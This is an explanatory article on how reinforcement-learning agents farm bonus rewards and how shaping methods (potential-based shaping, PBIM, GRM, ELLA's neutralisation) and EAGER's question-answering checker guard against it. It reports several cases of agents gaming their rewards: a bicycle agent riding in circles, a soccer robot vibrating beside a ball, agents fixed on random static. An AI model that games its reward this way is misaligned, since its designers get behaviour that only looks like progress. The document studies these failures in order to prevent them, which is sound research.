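# How reinforcement learning agents farm bonus rewards, and how a pretrained answer-checker can stop them

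## How bonus rewards work and how agents farm them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change in response, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. In many tasks the agent is rewarded only for finishing the whole job, which it may almost never do by chance, so designers add smaller rewards, called bonuses, for signs of progress. Agents sometimes learn to collect the bonuses without finishing the job. Researchers have documented this since the 1990s and have tried to prevent it with formulas that fix the size and form of the bonus, and with trained models that evaluate the agent's behaviour before granting a bonus.

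### Policies, returns and sparse rewards

The rule by which an agent chooses its actions is its policy. Today the policy is usually a neural network, which takes in what the agent observes and puts out a probability for each possible action. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the sequence of observations and actions in it is a trajectory. The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines as a weighted sum of all the rewards to come:

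G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the hundredth step adds about 0.37 to the return. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100. A small reward that repeats forever can therefore add more to the return than a large one that comes once, and some bonus farming depends on this.

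The reward for completing the real task is called the task reward, or extrinsic reward. Designers often make it sparse, giving 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. A sparse reward is easy to specify, but agents learn slowly from it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that every failed trajectory then has the same total reward, so the agent has nothing to guide its search until it first reaches a goal. An agent that stops one step short scores the same as one that never moves. Even after a success, the learning algorithm must work out which of the many actions along the way contributed to it.

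In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with the goal in the room furthest from the start. The agent could move forward, look left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing, and it received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. With that reward alone, it never found the goal in any trial. When the researchers added a bonus for surprising observations, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

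### Kinds of bonus

A bonus is any reward a designer adds to the task reward to guide learning. Researchers also call it an auxiliary, intrinsic or shaping reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) writes the total reward at each step as r = rᵉ + ηrⁱ, where rᵉ is the task reward, rⁱ is the bonus, and η is a scaling factor the designer can shrink during training.

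The simplest bonuses reward progress towards a goal, such as each metre a walking robot covers. Others reward sub-objectives, which are intermediate achievements on the way to completing the task. For example, an agent that has to open a locked red door needs the red key first, so a designer might reward it for picking up keys.

Novelty bonuses require no knowledge of the task. A count-based bonus shrinks as the agent returns to the same situation, for instance in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits. A prediction-error bonus, often called curiosity, uses a second network to predict what the agent will observe next and gives a bonus based on the size of the error. Unfamiliar places are hard to predict, so the error serves as a measure of novelty. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, with no task reward, in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari video games. One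 version outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers attribute this to game designers, who tend to lay out levels so that playing well keeps leading to new things. In games without that correlation, the curious agent sometimes did worse than the random one.

Two more kinds of bonus reward came with language models. Developers may reward a model for using a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, while it works on a question. They may also reward the quality of each reasoning step, as scored by a separate model called a process reward model.

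*Finite Markov Decision Processes* makes an old argument against rewarding sub-objectives. It advises rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program that also earned reward for taking pieces might find a way to take them and lose the game. On this view, the reward should communicate what the designer wants achieved, and knowledge about how to achieve it belongs elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy. The advice is good when the agent occasionally wins. But in the nine-room maze, an agent given only the task reward never learned anything, which is why designers still use bonuses despite the risk.

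Bonus rewards carry a risk of bonus farming, in which an agent collects bonuses through behaviour that does not advance the real task. This is a form of reward hacking, which means maximising a reward in a way its designer did not intend. It helps to separate cases of repetition, distraction and meaningless completion, because these are different failures and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

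### Repetition

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an attempt to train an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned the bonus whenever it approached the goal and lost nothing as it turned back.

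Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the mistake using a simple chain of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move along the chain earns a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. If the agent also gets a bonus of 3 for each move along the chain in the right direction, a step forward earns +2 and a step back −1, so stepping forward and back returns the agent to where it began with a gain of 1. Because Klassen uses no discounting, an agent that repeats this forever accumulates unlimited reward, while one that goes straight to the goal from the far end gets 106.

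With discounting, the best policy depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, shuttling endlessly between two neighbouring positions is worth about 51 and finishing about 103, so the best policy still finishes. At γ = 0.999, shuttling is worth about 501 and finishing about 106, so the agent does better by shuttling. Raising γ to make the agent more far-sighted would therefore let it farm a bonus that had been harmless.

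The chain also suggests a test that a designer can do on paper. For any loop that returns the agent to an earlier situation, the designer adds up the rewards and penalties along the way. If the total is positive, the agent can farm the loop, and whether farming earns more than finishing depends on γ and the length of the episode. The test catches other cases from the same period. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a soccer robot from the 1990s that earned a bonus for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

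A designer can stop an agent from collecting a bonus repeatedly by capping it. If the agent gets the bonus for touching the ball only once per episode, vibrating against the ball gives it nothing after the first contact. A designer can also subtract as much reward when the agent loses progress as the bonus adds when it makes progress, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping. A cruder fix is to scale the bonus down until the bad behaviour disappears. Forbes and colleagues point out that this can also make the bonus useless, and that it does not in general guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

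### Distraction

Novelty bonuses have a different weakness, which is that random events can keep triggering them. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber's original 1991 formulation of curiosity rewarded prediction error directly, and this soon caused problems in environments with random events. For example, random static on a television is never predictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction error can keep earning the bonus by sitting in front of it.

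Burda and colleagues had not seen this effect in their games, so they tested the thought experiment by adding a television to the nine-room maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes the outcome as an agent that switches channels forever instead of moving. Burda and colleagues give a milder account, in which the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs. The problem can also occur without anyone adding a television. Forbes and colleagues mention a programmer who trained an agent to play Pokémon with a novelty bonus and ran into a version of the problem with the game's bushes, whose images are naturally noisy.

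A cap like the one that stops the vibrating robot does little here. Static never shows the same picture twice, so the agent keeps earning bonuses even under a rule that gives only one for each new observation.

Researchers have long tried to prevent this distraction with better measures of novelty. Schmidhuber's first remedy was to reward a fall in prediction error, since the error on pure noise never falls. A later method computed the error only on features that the agent's actions could affect, which filtered out a television playing by itself. The method failed when the agent had a remote control, because the static then depended on the agent's actions. That failure motivated random network distillation, which rewards the error in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested random network distillation in a maze where the agent carried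 the television and could watch it at any moment. The bonus was still highest when the agent watched the static. The paper's modification reduced the attraction but did not remove it.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that more training would not fix this problem for several common bonuses, because the fault is in what the bonuses reward. Their example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display switched off. Play mode keeps the display running with random digits and colours whose odds the agent already knows, but the agent loses the chance to learn at startup whether the alarm will ring. Under a bonus for surprise, every optimal policy chooses play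 mode, for any discount factor between 0 and 1. A count-based bonus gives the same result whenever the scoring runs for 64 steps or more.

The remedy with the strongest theoretical support rewards information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. The thousandth toss of a coin is as hard to predict as the first, but the agent learns almost nothing about the coin from it. A prediction-error bonus still rewards that toss, while an information-gain bonus gives close to zero. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses of this class fade to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about its environment. Viteri and colleagues add a guarantee for information gain summed without discounting. If the agent is choosing among finitely many possible worlds and rules none of them out in advance, the bonus rises with every strict improvement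 in exploration. In large environments, designers have to approximate information gain, for example from the disagreement among several networks, and how well the guarantee holds then depends on how accurate the approximation is.

### Meaningless completion

An agent can also farm bonuses without looping or any source of noise. *EAGER* (Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2022) uses BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms containing coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agent receives a written instruction, such as "put the red ball next to the blue box", and earns the task reward only for carrying it out.

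Suppose a designer splits this task into sub-objectives and gives a one-time bonus for each of them: picking up the red ball, reaching the blue box, and setting one object down beside another. An agent could pick up the red ball and drop it, walk to the blue box, and then carry a green key across the room and leave it beside a grey ball. It would collect every bonus, but the red ball would still be where the agent dropped it. The chess program that takes pieces and loses the game is a hypothetical case of the same failure.

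The remedies for the bicycle and the television do not help here, because each bonus is already given only once and no random display is involved. The reward needs to depend on how the events relate to each other, which is hard to write into a formula. Most reward formulas use only the current situation and action, or a single change from one situation to the next. Picking up the red ball is the same event in a successful trajectory and in the one above, so such a formula has to give it the same reward in both. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the general problem with an instruction from the video game Minecraft, to shear a sheep for its wool. It can be hard to tell from one moment, or from one change, whether the agent has done it. As one solution, the survey describes a trained model that scores a run of recent video frames against the written goal.

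A designer could still tighten the conditions and give the bonus for reaching the blue box only while the agent is carrying the red ball. That would work fairly well for this one instruction, but the designer would need suitable conditions for every instruction, and one family of BabyAI tasks, which chains two commands with "before" or "after", contains over 1.5 million instructions. Tight conditions also penalise sensible detours, such as putting the ball down to fetch a key. The strictest condition, that the ball ends up beside the box, is the same as the sparse task reward.

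Limiting the size of the bonuses solves only part of the problem. If the bonuses add up to less than the reward for success, the best policy is still to do the task. But an agent that has never succeeded can learn only from its failures, and the one with the green key scores highest. Training can push the agent towards that behaviour long before it finds the real goal.

Detecting meaningless completion requires judging the trajectory as a whole. To do this, the designer makes the bonus depend on a checker, a model trained to evaluate what the agent has done so far. In EAGER, the checker is a question-answering model, and the agent gets no bonus when the model finds no meaningful answer in the trajectory. Such a checker can account for the order of events and the relations between them without a hand-written rule for each instruction. It can also make mistakes, and the agent can learn to repeat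 any meaningless trajectory that earns a bonus across episodes.

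## Setting the bonus so that success pays more than failure

A checker that wrongly approves a meaningless trajectory does more harm when the bonus is large and the agent keeps it, and designers control both. Some ways of setting a bonus are proven to have policy invariance, meaning that the best policies with the bonus are exactly the best policies without it. The proofs depend on assumptions about the task, and designers who want faster learning often use bonuses that the proofs don't cover.

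### Potential-based shaping

In the chain of four positions, the agent could profit by stepping forward and back, because it gave up none of its bonus on the way back. Klassen's slides present the solution that Ng, Harada and Russell published in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for situations closer to success. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

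F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well. Without discounting, a step forward still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a step back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. The loop therefore loses 2, the same as two steps with no bonus. Going straight to the goal from the far end still earns 106, so the agent gets as much encouragement along the way as before. This fix also works for a far-sighted agent. At γ = 0.999, moving back and forth forever between the first two positions is now worth about −1,000, the total penalty for the steps alone, instead of 501.

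The reason is that the bonuses along any trajectory cancel. Written out with discounting, they add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and every later potential cancels the same way. If the task never ends, discounting shrinks the last leftover term to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change this value because it depends only on where the agent started.

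Klassen gives a short proof that also covers tasks with random events. Let Q(s, a) be the best return the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. It equals the expected value of the next reward plus the discounted best return from the situation that follows:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here E stands for the average over whatever might happen next, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

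Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the same equation for the task with the bonus included, so the best return with the bonus is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, so the bonus doesn't change which action is best.

The same subtraction works for any policy, so the bonus doesn't change how far a policy falls short of the best one. This is useful in practice because trained agents rarely reach the exact optimum.

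Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus for moving between situations can lead to a worse policy in some task, unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. The methods later in this section get around this result by making such assumptions.

Whether the agent learns faster depends on the choice of potential, since policy invariance alone does not guarantee it. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best achievable return from each situation. With that potential, the best return including the bonus is zero everywhere, which makes learning easy. Nobody knows this quantity before solving the task, so designers estimate it. In one grid world from the 1999 paper, each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives roughly the number of steps still needed, and the potential is minus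 that number. A second grid world has numbered flags that the agent must collect in order, and its potential rises with each flag. A potential can therefore include sub-objectives, and Forbes and colleagues report that potentials of this kind helped the agent learn more quickly to reach a series of goals.

### Episodes that end

Most training episodes end, either at the goal or at a time limit, so the last term no longer vanishes. The bonuses then add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), where N is the number of steps and s_N is the final situation. The agent can influence this total by influencing where it ends up.

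Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 and has a potential of 0, while another spot has a potential of 3. An agent that starts at potential 0 and waits in that spot until the 50-step time limit collects bonuses totaling 3 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 1.8, which is more than it could get by reaching the goal.

Forbes and colleagues credit the correction to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ. The designer treats the potential as 0 at the end of every episode, wherever the agent is. The bonus for the final move then subtracts all the potential the agent has built up, so the total is −Φ(s₀) again. A successful trajectory and a failed one from the same start therefore receive the same total bonus, and only the timing of the additions and subtractions differs.

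### Bonuses from a learned model

A hand-written potential is a fixed function of the situation, but most novelty bonuses are not. The bonus from random network distillation, for example, comes from a network that keeps training, so it depends on everything the agent has seen before. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that gives such bonuses the same guarantee, called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM).

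Their starting point is that any stream of bonuses is already a difference between two quantities. If U_t is the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode, then the bonus at step t is

F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}

This has the potential-based form with Φ_t = −U_t. The agent needs only the bonus itself, so nobody has to know U_t in advance. PBIM grants the bonuses as usual until the last step, then replaces the last bonus with a penalty that cancels all the earlier ones. Because later rewards are discounted, the penalty has to be larger than the bonuses it cancels. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from ten steps earlier takes a penalty of about 1.11. The proof requires that a bonus never depend on actions the agent takes later. This rules out bonuses for "empowerment", which value a situation partly by what the agent could do from it.

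Forbes and colleagues argue that bonuses are useful even though a final penalty cancels them out, because the bonuses affect the agent's behaviour long before it learns about the penalty. The drawback of this delay is that, early in training, the agent may learn that situations near the end of an episode are bad simply because the penalty arrives there. A normalised version subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the bonuses and the final penalty both average zero.

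Generalized reward matching (GRM), which the same group introduced in an extended paper later that year, lets the designer choose when to take each bonus back:

F′_t = F_t − Σ γ^(i−t) m(t, i) F_i

The sum runs over all steps i up to t, and m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the designer takes back at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and the designer can't take back a bonus before the agent has received it. Taking everything back at the end gives PBIM, while taking each bonus back immediately leaves no bonus. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM covers every potential-based bonus that preserves the best policies, and they test delays of 1 and 10 steps.

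The main experiment uses DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has up to 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, where it receives a reward of 1. The bonus is α/n, where n counts the agent's visits to the same square during the episode, with separate counts for when it is carrying the key. This can make waiting worthwhile, because waiting one step earns a bonus of α/(n + 1) and reduces the discounted final reward by at most 1 − γ. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, an agent that waits on a square after one visit earns 0.0025 and loses up to 0.01. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, it earns 0.0125 and loses at most 0.005, so it gains by waiting.

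| Bonus | Steps to converge, α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Final episode length | Steps to converge, α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Final episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million | 35.9 | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Plain novelty bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalised | 2.29 million | 37.1 | did not converge | 634.7 |
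| GRM, 10-step delay, normalised | 1.85 million | 36.8 | 1.19 million | 38.0 |

When delaying did not increase the agent's total reward, the plain bonus worked nearly as well as the other methods. When delaying did increase it, the agent with the plain bonus took 62 steps to finish, compared with 38 under GRM, and needed five times as much training. PBIM without normalisation never learned the task at this setting, even though its proof still holds there, because the proof concerns the best policy and does not guarantee that the agent will find it.

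The researchers also tried an environment where a novelty bonus doesn't help. In Cliff Walking, the agent walks along the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 moves away. It loses 1 for each ordinary move, loses 100 for falling and gains 100 at the goal. Without any bonus, the agent found the shortest path in about 500 episodes. With a large bonus from random network distillation, it took around 4,000 episodes to reach similar rewards. The normalised versions of PBIM and GRM learned about as fast as the agent with no bonus. In the final tests, GRM with a one-step delay and the agent with no bonus both consistently took the shortest path.

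These are small environments, and the results did not carry over to a hard one. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards and long episodes. PBIM never scored a point, because its final penalty grows exponentially with the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from a thousand steps earlier requires a penalty of about 23,000. GRM did best with a delay of one step, but even then it scored below the plain novelty bonus. A method that shrinks the bonus to zero by the middle of training also scored below the plain bonus. It did well at first, but declined as the bonus disappeared and never recovered.

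The group's new method, ADOPS, keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. It adjusts a bonus only when an action looks worse than the current policy on task reward alone but better with the bonus, or the reverse. One version, which phases in the adjustment during training, outscored the plain bonus. Unlike a potential, ADOPS needs estimates of future task reward, and its guarantee depends on those estimates becoming accurate.

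All of these methods add a bonus to the task reward rather than replacing it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the guarantees apply directly only in that case. If a learned model's score replaces the task reward, the designer needs a separate argument to show that the score agrees with the original objective. Bahrpeyma also distinguishes a rule that changes during training from a fixed rule that gives different results as the agent's situation changes. EAGER's checker is a fixed rule, since it finishes training before the agent starts.

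### A cap, a limit and a final subtraction

A checker that reads whole trajectories does not fit easily into a potential defined over single situations. EAGER takes its rules for giving bonuses from *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), an earlier method for the same BabyAI environment that gives bonuses for sub-objectives, which are short instructions such as "go to the red ball". One network detects when the agent has carried out a short instruction, and another learns during training which short instructions help with the full one. The agent receives a bonus of λ (lambda) for each relevant short instruction it completes.

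ELLA caps this bonus at one payment per sub-objective in each episode, which rules out loops like the bicycle's.

When the agent completes the full task, ELLA takes back every bonus from that episode. This is neutralisation. If the task reward at the final step N is r_N, the agent actually receives

r′_N = r_N − Σ γ^(t−N) λ

where the sum runs over the steps t at which it earned a bonus. As in PBIM, the subtraction grows with the delay, so that a successful trajectory has exactly the return it would have had without bonuses. BabyAI's episodes are short enough to keep this manageable. At γ = 0.99, a bonus from 40 steps earlier costs about 1.5 times its original size, although over the 512 steps of the longest task in EAGER's experiments the factor could reach about 170.

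Without neutralisation, an agent that already knew how to complete the task could earn more by visiting extra objects on the way. With it, a detour only delays the task reward. The agent keeps its bonuses when it fails, however, so ELLA also limits their size:

λ < γᴴ r_H / k

H is the maximum length of an episode, r_H is the task reward for finishing at the last possible moment, and k is the number of sub-objectives. The right-hand side is the value of the least valuable success divided by the largest number of bonuses a failed episode could collect.

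Mirchandani and colleagues considered taking the bonuses back after failures too, as PBIM does. This would preserve the best policies, but they decided against it because every failure would then have a total return of zero, which might slow learning. PBIM's results in DoorKey show that an agent can still learn from bonuses it later gives back. However, the penalty weakens the signal once the agent has learned to expect it. According to Forbes and colleagues, this is why PBIM converged more slowly than the plain bonus in the easiest setting.

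### Why these rules preserve the best policy

The proof treats the episode's history so far as part of the agent's state, so that the bonus can depend on all of it. A checker needs this. The proof then compares what the agent can still gain by finishing with what it can gain by never finishing.

Let P be the total value of the bonuses the agent has already received in this episode, discounted back to the start. If the agent finishes at step N, it gives back both these and any bonuses it collects from now on. What it still stands to gain, discounted in the same way, is

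γᴺ r_N − P

Nothing the agent does now can change P. The agent can improve this figure only by finishing sooner, which is also the best policy without bonuses.

If the agent never finishes, it keeps P and adds some further amount B. It gains B from this point on. Finishing is therefore better whenever γᴺ r_N − P > B, or

γᴺ r_N > P + B

The cap limits P and B together to at most k bonuses, so P + B is at most kλ. A success is worth at least γᴴ r_H. If λ is below the limit, then kλ is less than γᴴ r_H and the inequality holds. Whenever the agent can still complete the task in time, it does best by completing it as quickly as possible.

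The argument works for any bonus that is at most λ and is given at most once per sub-objective. Carta and colleagues can therefore apply it to EAGER, where the sub-objectives are questions about the instruction. EAGER multiplies λ by the checker's confidence in its answer, which is at most 1, and removes each question once the agent has received the bonus for it. The proof does not require the checker to be right. Even if the checker approved every answer in every trajectory, the best policy would still be to do the task.

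The rules depend on knowing more about the task than the converse that Ng and colleagues proved assumes, so they do not contradict it. The designer has to know the length of the longest possible episode and the smallest reward for success, and the task must give no reward before it is complete. That last condition is easy to break by accident. ELLA and EAGER were each also tested with RIDE, a bonus for actions that change the environment substantially. Adding RIDE's bonuses to the reward meant the calculation of λ no longer applied, and both groups had to tune the bonus sizes by trial and error.

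### The limit in numbers

The limit can make the bonus very small. In BabyAI, the reward for completing a task at step t is 20(1 − 0.9t/H), so it falls from nearly 20 at the start of an episode to 2 at the end. ELLA's simplest task allows 128 steps and has 36 short instructions. With γ = 0.99, the limit on λ is about 0.015, less than a thousandth of the reward for a quick success.

Mirchandani and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the task to relax the limit. If the best policy always finishes well before the end of the episode, the designer can replace H with that shorter time. The designer can also count only the sub-objectives available in a given layout. The researchers found that the larger bonuses this allows could speed up learning.

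Carta and colleagues follow this advice. They assume that a trained agent needs at most N steps, and set λ = γᴺ r_N / k. In PutNextTo-Local, the agent must put one object next to another in a single room. There are four questions (k = 4), an episode lasts up to 128 steps, and N is 40. A success at step 128 is worth 0.99¹²⁸ × 2, or about 0.55, and dividing by four gives a strict limit of about 0.14 for λ. A success at step 40 earns 14.375, which is worth about 9.6 after discounting. Dividing that by four gives 2.4, the value used in the experiments.

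The table compares the published values with the strict limit for each of EAGER's four tasks. The strict limits and ratios were calculated from the published settings and do not appear in the paper.

| Task | Questions (k) | Maximum steps (H) | Assumed steps (N) | λ used | Strict limit on λ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutNextTo-Local | 4 | 128 | 40 | 2.4 | 0.14 | 17 |
| PutNextTo-Medium | 4 | 256 | 80 | 1.6 | 0.038 | 42 |
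| Unlock-Medium | 2 | 128 | 40 | 4.8 | 0.28 | 17 |
| Sequence-Medium | 9 | 512 | 185 | 0.23 | 0.0013 | about 180 |

The larger values are still safe for an agent that can finish within N steps, but an agent in the middle of training usually cannot. Suppose an agent in PutNextTo-Local collects all four bonuses at step 30, with the checker fully confident, and then fails. Its return is 4 × 2.4 × 0.99³⁰, or about 7.1. If it instead completes the task at step 80, the task reward is 8.75 and the return is about 3.9. Any success later than about step 54 is worth less than that failure. Carta and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their settings.

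With neutralisation, the problem appears in the reward for the final step. An agent that earned all four bonuses at step 30 and completes the task at step 80 receives 8.75 for the task and loses 15.9 for the bonuses, for a final reward of −7.1. If it stops just short of completing the task, it loses nothing. Training would therefore discourage this agent from finishing until it had learned to finish faster.

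At λ = 2.4, a failure can earn more than a slow success unless the checker withholds bonuses. With two bonuses from step 30 instead of four, a failure is worth about 3.6, slightly less than the success at step 80, and completing the task adds about 0.8 at the final step. With three, the failure is worth 5.3, and completing the task leaves the agent about 3.2 worse off. In this example, the checker would have to withhold at least two of the four bonuses until the agent had nearly completed the task. Lower confidence would also help, since it shrinks the bonuses.

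A designer who does not trust the checker that far can reduce λ towards the strict limit. At 0.14, four bonuses are worth at most about 0.55, so even a checker that approved everything could not make failing better than succeeding at the last step. The bonuses would also be small next to task rewards of up to 20. Before the agent first succeeds, there are no task rewards to outweigh them, but the learning signal may still be too weak. Mirchandani and colleagues note that if λ is too small to have an effect, multiplying both the bonus and the task reward by the same constant can help. This keeps their ratio the same, so it does not weaken the guarantee.

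EAGER's text restricts neutralisation to successful trajectories, but its pseudocode subtracts the bonus at the end of every episode. ELLA's pseudocode checks for success before subtracting. The difference matters to anyone reimplementing EAGER, because subtracting after failures would remove the net bonus from failed trajectories, which the method relies on to guide the agent.

### When success depends on chance

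ELLA's proof compares finishing with not finishing, as if the agent could choose between them, but in many tasks it can only choose how to try. Neutralisation cancels the bonuses on successes but leaves them on failures, so a policy can gain by failing in a way that earns more bonuses.

The following example, which is not in either paper, shows how this can change the best policy. Suppose a success is worth 1, and ignore discounting. Route A succeeds half the time and earns no bonus when it fails. Route B succeeds 45% of the time and earns bonuses of 0.2 when it fails. Without bonuses, route A is better, at 0.50 against 0.45. With bonuses and neutralisation, the expected returns are

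Route A: 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.50

Route B: 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.56

The agent now does better on the route that succeeds less often, even though the bonuses respect ELLA's limit and a failure never earns more than a success. The checker might not have made a mistake either, since route B could pass several objects that are relevant to the task while route A goes through an empty corridor.

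Route B overtakes route A only because their failures earn different bonuses. In this example, any failure bonus above about 0.09 on route B is enough to reverse the order, and a smaller one would be enough if the two success rates were closer. No fixed positive λ can therefore guarantee policy invariance in every task with chance outcomes. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because its proof averages over everything that might happen next. Taking the bonuses back after failures as well as successes would also restore the original order, but it has the drawback that Mirchandani and colleagues wanted to avoid.

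BabyAI's actions have predictable effects, but objects start in random places and the agent sees only part of its surroundings, so it may have to choose where to search before it knows where the target is. In a single small room with 128 steps, a good policy should almost always have time to recover from a wrong guess, so the proof's assumption is reasonable. The assumption is less likely to hold in larger environments, or in any task where an early choice can make success impossible.

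A small bonus at least limits how much the success rate can suffer. If failures can earn at most b and a success is worth 1, the agent will prefer a less reliable policy only if its success rate is at most b lower. In PutNextTo-Local, if every success came at step 40, bonuses at the strict limit would put b at about 0.06, limiting the loss to about six percentage points. At λ = 2.4, the four bonuses together could be worth almost as much as the success, and the limit would be close to 100 percentage points.

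## How the answer-checker decides whether to pay

A limit on λ restricts how much an agent can gain by failing, but within that limit the checker determines which behaviour is rewarded. EAGER's question-answering model is based on the idea that if the agent has carried out an instruction, its trajectory should contain enough information to fill in a word missing from that instruction.

### Turning the instruction into questions

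At the start of each episode, EAGER hides one noun or adjective of the instruction at a time. "Put the red ball next to the blue box" becomes four questions:

- Put the ___ ball next to the blue box. (red)
- Put the red ___ next to the blue box. (ball)
- Put the red ball next to the ___ box. (blue)
- Put the red ball next to the blue ___. (box)

The instruction "Open the green door" gives two questions, one for "green" and one for "door". Standard language software can pick out the nouns and adjectives, so designers don't have to choose sub-objectives that suit the task, as they do with ELLA. The Farama Foundation's *Put Next*, a reference page for this family of tasks, lists six colours and three types of object (ball, box and key). Other tasks add doors, which makes ten possible words.

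Each question keeps all the other words of the instruction. To answer the first question properly, the checker has to find a ball that the agent put next to a blue box. A red ball elsewhere in the room should not count. A sub-objective such as "go to the red ball" does not include this relation between the ball and the box.

The masks never cover verbs or the words "before" and "after". Carta and colleagues acknowledge that in tasks with two chained commands, the resulting sub-objectives are unordered. The word "before" still appears in every question, but the agent earns no separate bonus for carrying out the commands in the right order.

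### From an answer to a bonus

The checker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, in a version built to process whole episodes. It takes three inputs:

- the question
- every observation so far, each a grid of 8 × 8 squares with three numbers per square for the object's shape, colour and state
- every action so far

Its output is a probability for each possible answer. The policy is a separate network, and training the agent does not change the checker.

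An episode then runs as follows.

1. EAGER generates the questions and puts them on a list of open questions.
2. The agent takes an action and receives a new observation.
3. The checker processes each open question together with the trajectory so far, and EAGER takes the most probable answer.
4. If that answer is the hidden word, the agent receives λ times its probability, and EAGER removes the question from the list.
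5. If it is anything else, the agent receives nothing for that question, which stays open for the next step.
6. When the episode ends, neutralisation settles the bonuses, and the learning algorithm updates the policy.

The reward at step t is therefore

r′_t = r_t + λ Σ p_t(q)

where r_t is the task reward and p_t(q) is the probability of the checker's answer to question q. The sum runs over the open questions that the checker answers correctly at that step. ELLA pays at most λ per step, but EAGER can pay for several questions at once.

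Carta and colleagues weight the bonus by the model's confidence because many trajectories can fit the same instruction. They argue that a person comparing these trajectories would prefer the simplest. A convoluted trajectory should be harder for the model to interpret, which lowers its confidence and therefore the bonus.

The checker's confidence in its first correct answer fixes the agent's reward for that question. If the checker correctly answers "red" with probability 0.3 at step 8, the agent gets 0.3λ and can't earn more from that question, even if the probability would have reached 0.9 by step 12. There is also no minimum confidence. With ten words and the option of no answer, the most probable answer may have a probability only slightly above 1/11, or about 9%.

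### The origin in summary scoring

Carta and colleagues adapted this scheme from methods for grading machine-written summaries. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) scores a summary without needing a human-written one for comparison. It generates questions from the source document and tries to answer them from the summary, to measure how much of the content survived. It also generates questions from the summary and checks the answers against the document, to catch invented claims. On a set of news summaries, its scores had an average correlation of 0.335 with expert ratings. The correlation for BERTScore, which compares a summary with human-written ones, was 0.118 with one human-written summary and 0.231 with eleven. *Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to texts that describe structured data.

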